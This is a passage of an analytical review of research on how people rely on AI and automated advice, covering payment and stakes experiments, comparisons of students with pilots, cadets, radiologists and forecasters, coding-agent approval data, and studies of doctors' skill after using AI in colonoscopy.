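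An earlier summary of the same research, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues' *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which payment seemed to make people put unproductive effort into their own judgement instead of using the algorithm. It also reports that incentives improved performance, which the 2024 abstract does not claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus made no significant difference. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. For raters who had search results and evidence from an AI, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%.

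| Experiment | What participants could gain or lose | Change in reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith | $0.80 per error, from a $2 bonus | Very slightly more use of correct advice |
| Johnson | £4.50 instead of £1.50, with a graver story | More use of wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents per answer | Fewer requests for advice that was nearly always wrong |
| *When Thinking Pays Off* | Bonuses on all or some cases | Much less, even where the AI was better |
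| Greiner and colleagues | Pay for performance or a tournament | More |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | A bonus for accuracy | No significant reduction in over-reliance |

Payment seems to change effort more predictably than it changes reliance. Experimental economists reached a similar view long before these studies. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that payment most often left average performance unchanged. It helped mainly in tasks where trying harder produces better answers.

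That fits several of the results on AI advice. Extra effort does little to help someone who cannot tell a fake hotel review from a real one. In a price-estimation task, a person who thinks harder may realise that the algorithm knows more than she does, while someone trying to remember a film may decide to trust her own memory. Whether payment increases or decreases handover probably depends on whether thinking harder leads people to trust the algorithm or themselves more.

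### Harm to other people

The patients and companies in the stories do not exist, so a participant who chooses badly harms nobody. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment, choices could affect real children. Students avoided the algorithm more often in the grave stories, but making the donations real did not reduce delegation to the AI. Even so, the donation experiment left no child worse off than before, whereas someone deciding whether to let an AI read scans can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

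Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck ran a paid experiment in which people followed AI advice too readily in uncertain situations, often at a financial cost to third parties as well as themselves. This shows that the prospect of harming someone else is not enough to prevent over-reliance, but the experiment did not measure how much more participants would have relied on the AI if only their own money had been at stake.

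To measure that, researchers have to vary who bears the consequences while keeping the task the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) partly does this with six tasks that differ in whether the outcome affects other people and whether it touches on the participant's identity. Participants choose among AI advisers they have already tried, or decline AI help. The study builds on earlier evidence that people are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions about third parties. However, a message to a friend differs from a private decision in more than who is affected, a problem Filiz and colleagues also had with their six stories.

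### Choosing an adviser and using advice

These experiments measured different decisions, so their findings can't be combined into one forecast that grave consequences make people avoid AI and money makes them use it more carefully. The students in the story experiments chose between two advisers before seeing any advice, and they knew exactly how accurate each one was. Most participants in the paid experiments saw a particular piece of advice and decided what to do with it, without knowing how often the AI was right. So a fall of 13 percentage points in the share of people choosing an algorithm cannot be added to a change in how far people move their estimates towards its advice.

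A preference for one kind of adviser may not affect how people use its advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, studied people forecasting geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a mixture of the two. These preferences made no difference to how much the advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

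So if a hospital's doctors say in a survey that they would rather have a colleague's opinion than an AI's, the hospital should not assume that they will ignore the AI's opinion once it is on the screen. The preference could still affect earlier decisions, such as whether the hospital buys the system or a doctor opens it. People also grant standing permissions in advance, so the story experiments, despite their fictional stakes, may be more relevant to those permissions than to everyday use of advice.

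Employees also have something at stake that none of these experiments varied, such as having to justify a decision to a supervisor.

### Extrapolating from a few dollars

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) tested how far choices at low stakes predict choices at higher ones. Participants chose between safer and riskier lotteries with prizes of a few dollars, then with the prizes multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. They became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real, but chose much as before when they were hypothetical. An experiment that only describes high stakes may therefore miss most of the effect of real ones, and behaviour can keep changing as stakes rise well beyond the amounts that researchers usually pay.

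Greater caution could increase or decrease handover, since a cautious doctor may fear the AI's mistakes or her own. Haduong and Smith gave their workers a version of Holt and Laury's test and found that it did not usefully predict the workers' reliance on AI.

Even if all the small-stakes experiments agreed, they would not establish what happens at large stakes. For example, Marcoccia and colleagues found that requests for AI advice fell from 5.27 out of six with no payment to 4.53 with 10 cents at stake per answer. Many curves pass through these two points. The table shows the number of requests three of them imply at higher amounts.

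| Assumed relationship | $1 per answer | $10,000 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 10 cents has the same effect | Below zero | Below zero |
| The effect grows with the logarithm of the payment | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| The effect stops growing after 10 cents | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first curve is impossible, since it predicts that requests will reach zero at about 71 cents and then become negative. The other two are plausible, and their predictions at $10,000 differ by a factor of more than four. Recruiting more participants at zero and 10 cents would measure those points more precisely but would not help choose between the curves. Testing more amounts would help within the tested range. If the effect had levelled off between $1 and $100, for example, it would be more reasonable to expect it to stay level at $1,000.

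A trend measured between stakes of zero and $2 is almost no evidence about how people decide when a mistake could kill a patient or bankrupt a company. It can show that people respond to incentives in a particular task, and perhaps by what mechanism. But as the stakes rise, the decision eventually changes. Someone who could lose $10,000 on one answer would probably look it up, ask a friend or refuse to take part, and most experiments do not allow all of these. Later success also cannot make up for a death, as it can for a large fine.

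Ethics rules keep experiments far below this level, since researchers cannot expose participants to ruin, or patients to serious harm, to test whether someone will trust a machine. Even the small losses in these studies were partly pretence, because Haduong and Smith gave every worker the same $5 bonus in the end and Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50. Nobody lost money by making mistakes. Evidence about the highest stakes has to come from people who already face them, such as radiologists, who read patients' scans as well as test cases.

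## Comparisons of students, the public and professionals

Researchers can test how much the choice of participants matters by giving professionals the same task as students or online workers, or a similar one. If professionals make the same mistakes with an AI system as students do, results from students are more useful for forecasting how professionals will behave. If professionals make fewer mistakes, or the opposite ones, forecasts based on students need correcting. These comparisons don't show the effect of higher stakes, because professionals in an experiment, such as pilots in a simulator, aren't putting passengers at risk.

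### Students and airline pilots

The best-known pair of experiments comes from aviation psychology in the late 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a computer. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

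The eight flights lasted just over an hour in total and contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 events, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not report how the students without the aid did on the six events for which the aid's instruction was wrong, but their total implies that they got nearly all of them right.

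| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it was silent, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

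Still, the students with the aid did better overall because it was usually right. On average, they gained 0.13 correct responses for each event the aid got right and lost 0.52 for each it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about one time in five.

In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998), pilots who normally flew highly automated airliners flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one such opportunity, in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The pilots had been told before the flight that five other indicators would help them confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire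 afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that some pilots also "remembered" seeing several of the other indicators of an engine fire, which had not been present. She argues that experience can work against pilots by leading them to see what they expect to see. A student who doesn't know which indicators accompany an engine fire could hardly make this mistake.

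These figures do not show that pilots trust automation more than students do. The students received six wrong instructions to press a button, while the pilots received a single false fire warning. A real fire could destroy an aircraft if ignored, so a pilot might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a student would need to press a button. The pilots' questionnaire answers are evidence against this explanation, but they had more time to think about those answers than about the warning.

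The pilots' experiment also varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, not whether they had automation, so it has no figure to compare with the 3% for students without the aid. Aviation Today reports that in another study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Automation therefore seems to affect pilots in the same direction as students, but the experiments cannot show which group errs more often.

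In an experiment with another 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. She was testing whether a second person would catch the first one's mistakes, as the second pilot on an airliner might be expected to. She reports that a parallel study of pilots also found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews.

Training helped the students more than having another person with them did. Those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when the automation gives none. If professionals resist automation bias better than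 students, it may therefore be because of what they have learned about automation rather than their job experience.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public on the same task. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

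The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. For the comparison, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public by saying there was no reason to expect the people who identify aircraft in real operations to do the task differently. The comparison with cadets partly tests that assumption.

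The results did not fit the assumption well. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets seemed no better at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues classified 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice.

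That second comparison is probably uninformative. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit this description. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, so cadets received advice in roughly 524 easier rounds. Since there were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds, yet the analysis contains 516.

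The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet, who then kept the answer. Counting these as rejections would bring both groups close to 50%, regardless of how they treated advice they disagreed with. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because participants were counted as following it only if they changed their answer.

The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

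The groups also responded differently to how the researchers described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of better-calibrated trust. Officers should care whether a system has been tested, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have made the cadets more accurate.

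The survey dates are also a problem, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the cadets did better partly because of exposure to AI, and they accept that some of that exposure reflects tools released since 2022. Civilian students surveyed in 2025 might have been more careful too.

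The cadets were also students, who had military training but had not yet served as officers. They took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit that did not depend on their accuracy. The survey could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice. The experiment is some evidence that a selected and trained group follows wrong advice less often than other young people. It is much weaker evidence of how an experienced officer would treat a targeting system in combat.

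### Forecasters who ignore good advice

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probabilities that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Everyone then received the same numerical advice and could revise their answers, but some were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

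The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so calling it algorithmic made little difference. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experienced lawyers took less advice than law students when estimating verdicts. Professionals' reluctance may therefore come more from confidence in their own judgement than from a dislike of machines.

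This confidence made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The online workers forecast better than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, because they made more use of it. The two groups did about equally well when the advice came from people.

Three forecasts are weak evidence of anyone's accuracy, though. Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. In their version, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The advice was very accurate on Tesla and fairly accurate on Britain, but it gave the sanctions only a 12% chance, and they came on 29 December, just before the deadline.

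| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | Did not happen | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Happened | 1.55 |
| Britain's withdrawal | 54% | Happened | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.68 |

On average, the advice scored worse than answering 50% to everything would have. If the sanctions had come three days later, its average would have been 0.18, which is very good. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals gave less weight to advice, because that result does not depend on how the events turned out. It is much weaker evidence that professionals generally lose accuracy by doing so.

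The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online workers, and the professionals were seven years older on average. Not all of the professionals forecast regularly. On a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), they averaged 3.7 for how often they made forecasts at work, compared with 2.3 for the online workers.

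### Experts and realistic tasks

In many other studies, experts and novices do different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI systems, most of which explained their recommendations. It found conflicting results on whether experts in a field show automation bias, even when the systems play a similar role.

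Their overview suggests why the disagreement is hard to settle. It lists 24 tasks in which people used a system other than a chatbot. In nine, the participants were experts in the subject, such as clinicians, and the tasks all came from a real working context. In the other 15, the participants had no such expertise, and none of the tasks had a real context. Because expertise and realism almost always went together, either could explain a difference between the two sets of studies.

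Suppose doctors reading patients' records follow wrong advice less often than online workers sorting abstract shapes. Their training may make the doctors better at spotting errors. But the records may also contain clues that would help any careful reader, while a picture of a shape offers no such clues. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give doctors an abstract task or novices a realistic one. Kahn and colleagues came close to the first by giving both groups the same artificial task.

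Another solution is to compare professionals with different amounts of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on the standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a chance to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

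| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were right only about half as often with a wrong suggestion as with a right one. They were doing their own kind of work, so an artificial task cannot explain the result. However, the test set was enriched, and 30% of the suggestions after the first ten mammograms were wrong.

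General training in AI does not seem to prevent the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

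The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. But even after a course on judging AI output, the doctors did worse when that output was wrong. The students in Skitka's study learned specifically about omission and commission errors just before the task, which may be more effective than a general course.

Experiments with many planted errors can make AI assistance look worse than it is. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, although the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Mistakes fell from about 13 in every 100 readings to fewer than 4, of which the AI may have caused nearly 2. The overall reduction can hide these new mistakes, but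 a hospital that looked only at automation bias might reject a useful system.

### When the professional sees the answer

The pilots and radiologists often followed wrong output, whereas the forecasters gave too little weight to advice. One plausible explanation is whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own answer. The forecasters, like the cadets, answered before seeing the advice, and experience tends to make people more confident in an answer they have already given. The pilots had no diagnosis of their own when the fire warning appeared, and the radiologists could see the suggested category while still forming a view. An expert in that position has no earlier answer to defend and must look for reasons to disagree.

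If this is right, the judge-advisor design exaggerates people's independence most when the participants are professionals. The explanation is still a guess, because these studies also differ in their tasks, time limits and consequences for mistakes. A good test would be to give radiologists and medical students the same scans and vary whether they see the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

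Time pressure probably matters as well. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots who saw conflicting information took longer, looked at more indicators and checked them again. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate. Pilots evidently know how to check a system's output but may not do so when they feel rushed.

Professionals therefore share the basic tendency towards automation bias, so the direction of an effect found in students can reasonably be expected to carry over to them, but its size is less predictable. Among radiologists, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it, and the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. Both comparisons suggest that student experiments will overstate commission errors among skilled staff, at least when they are good at the task itself. There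 is much less evidence about omission errors, because the cadets' survey could not measure them and the experiments with doctors concentrated on wrong advice.

The online workers' preference for algorithmic advice over human advice seems less likely to carry over. The national security professionals did not share it, and the cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as for an AI (6.5%). An organisation's specialists may not accept a recommendation just because it comes from an algorithm.

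None of these experiments let participants give a system standing permission to act alone. A specialist who disputes individual recommendations might refuse that permission, but she might equally be glad to hand over routine cases because she has harder ones waiting.

Apart from their training, the pilots had spent years flying with warning systems that were nearly always right, while the students had used their aid for about an hour. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from long use of such systems.

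## Studies of use over weeks and months

A participant who watches an AI answer 30 questions correctly can't confidently rule out an error rate of 9%, because an AI with that error rate would get 30 in a row right about 6% of the time. Someone who has seen 3,000 correct answers in a row can rule out anything much above 0.1%. People who use a good system for months therefore have a sound reason to check it less, and a drop in checking is evidence of complacency only if they check less than the remaining risk justifies.

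Other changes take more than an hour to appear. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless requests from an AI in one day may be too bored to read the next one. A pharmacist may learn that a system often gets unusual doses wrong and handle those prescriptions herself. If she hands over the rest for a year, she may get worse at the work and so less able to notice the system's mistakes.

### Monitoring over two hours

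Complacency can begin early. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

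After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation had variable reliability. Some participants in the constant-reliability group had automation that was consistently poor, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as good performance. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

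The experiment shows how complacency starts, but two hours is too short to show whether detection keeps falling, levels off or recovers after a bad failure. Failures were also common, as in many experiments, and people are worse at spotting rare ones.

### Coding agents over hundreds of sessions

Software companies can follow people for much longer, because their products record what users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Full automatic approval lets the agent act without asking. Laboratory experiments rarely offer this kind of standing permission.

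Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

Experienced users give a system more freedom and also interrupt it more often. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad command before it runs, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she lets actions run without approval, interrupting is her main way of stopping a mistake. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

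The switch to automatic approval would have to make a very large difference to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, and both kinds of session have equally many turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the two rates would have to be 1% and 21%. Something else probably contributed, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

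Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The figures also don't include the mistakes that nobody stopped, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns might be catching nearly all of the agent's errors or very few. Only a count of the missed errors would show whether she had become complacent.

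Approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests start agreeing without reading them, is hard to measure from approval rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence would be the same person approving more bad requests at the end of the day than at the start.

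### Whether experience caused the change

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". However, its figures compare users with different numbers of sessions, and people who dislike the agent don't reach 750 sessions.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 200 always give automatic approval and 800 never do. If 40% of the automatic approvers and 15% of the others complete 750 sessions, 80 automatic approvers and 120 others remain. The rate of automatic approval has risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

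The most experienced users were unusual. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so someone had to average almost five sessions a day to reach 750. Automatic approval also makes it easier to reach that many, because a person who doesn't have to approve each step can run several sessions at once.

Long studies can lose a large share of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. The follow-up survey let the researchers count those 108 as having zero use, whereas an analysis of people still using the product would have left them out.

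The product's settings also affected the figures, because new users started with manual approval and the rate of automatic approval had more room to rise than to fall. Some people may have wanted automatic approval from the first day but taken a while to find the setting. Others may have turned it on because their employer wanted more code, whatever they thought of the agent.

Users were also gaining experience while the agent improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the growth in autonomy, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This is reasonable, but daily improvements to the rest of the product would also produce a smooth trend.

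Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

Adjusting for such differences had a large effect elsewhere in that analysis. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users who seemed expert in the task and 5 for novices, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, the increase was 9% for each step on its five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% over four steps. A similar adjustment might also shrink the rise in automatic approval, although expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the agent.

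Most of what agents do is also low-risk. In Anthropic's separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it and undo a bad change. A doctor can't test a prescription in the same way, so she might never approve a system's actions automatically, however long she had used it.

The figures are good evidence of the absolute rate of handover among heavy users of one product in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that experience makes a given person hand over more. A company could test this by following all users from their first session, including those who later leave, and randomly assigning their starting setting.

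### Following the same people

Researchers who recruit their own participants can track some AI use over time, but usually not for long. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of research on extended AI use, controlled studies typically last weeks and lose participants along the way. Field studies can follow larger changes in society but can't establish their causes.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot in repeated sessions, and the researchers varied how personalised it was. In every version, participants found it more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the sessions went on. They may have been learning to ask better questions, or getting used to it. Either way, ratings from a single session would have understated how competent they eventually thought it was.

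A better opinion of an AI doesn't necessarily mean greater dependence on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a five-week experiment by the same researchers on social and emotional uses of AI. In that experiment, one group became more attached to the AI and more satisfied with it, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency. The researchers surveyed the same people a year later to find out what predicted problematic use, partly because five weeks might have been too short. Self-reports are also a weak measure of dependency, since people may not notice how much they depend on a tool until it is unavailable.

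*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured whether people would rather share their feelings with an AI or a human, which is closer to handover. In two experiments, sharing feelings with an AI a single time made people more likely to choose an AI the next time. The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a month-long study in which people talked to an AI every day. They randomly assigned participants to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations to test whether the subject affected later preferences.

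*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study of 1,400 American adults that included a control group without AI. Those assigned to an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the researchers asked them every week whether they preferred advice from AI or from people. But the control group answered only the first and last surveys, so the study has no comparison for the weeks in between.

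Few of these studies test what people can do once the AI is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested this with 67 people, who judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items without it. The chatbot helped them while they used it but didn't make them lastingly better at spotting false news. However, judging news was not their job, and they had no established professional skill to lose.

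### Detection without AI after months of use

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

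Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

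Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so the doctors seem to have been missing mainly less advanced growths.

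This was an observational study with no comparison centres, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after it began using AI.

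The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more patients under sedation, both of which should have raised detection. After they adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in that group. But they could adjust only for what the records contained, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

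Another reason for caution is that the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

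Even if the AI did cause the fall, the reason may be complacency rather than "deskilling". Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, even on days when it was off, and this habit might pass once the AI was gone for good. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

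In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as a more neutral term than "deskilling". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant only to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

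### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors lose access to AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a related measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

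| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any loss of attention may have been temporary.

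But their results don't rule out a substantial effect. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had never relied on it, removing it would have had little effect on their performance.

The trial lasted about two years for the inexperienced doctors, and their improvement through practice in that time may have hidden any harm the AI caused. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally, but it followed only six doctors.

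A longer study in Japan was also reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one hospital for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and they matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve.

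In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate in the group without AI. They suggested that the AI's marks distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* gave the rates as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but the numbers of cancers as 31 and 16.

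With 2,356 patients in each group, those numbers come to 1.3 and 0.7 per 100 patients, so the published percentages probably refer to growths, not patients. Advanced precancerous growths, which supposedly showed the same pattern, numbered 79 without AI and 72 with it, almost the same rate per patient. The case for distraction therefore looks weaker than the percentages imply.

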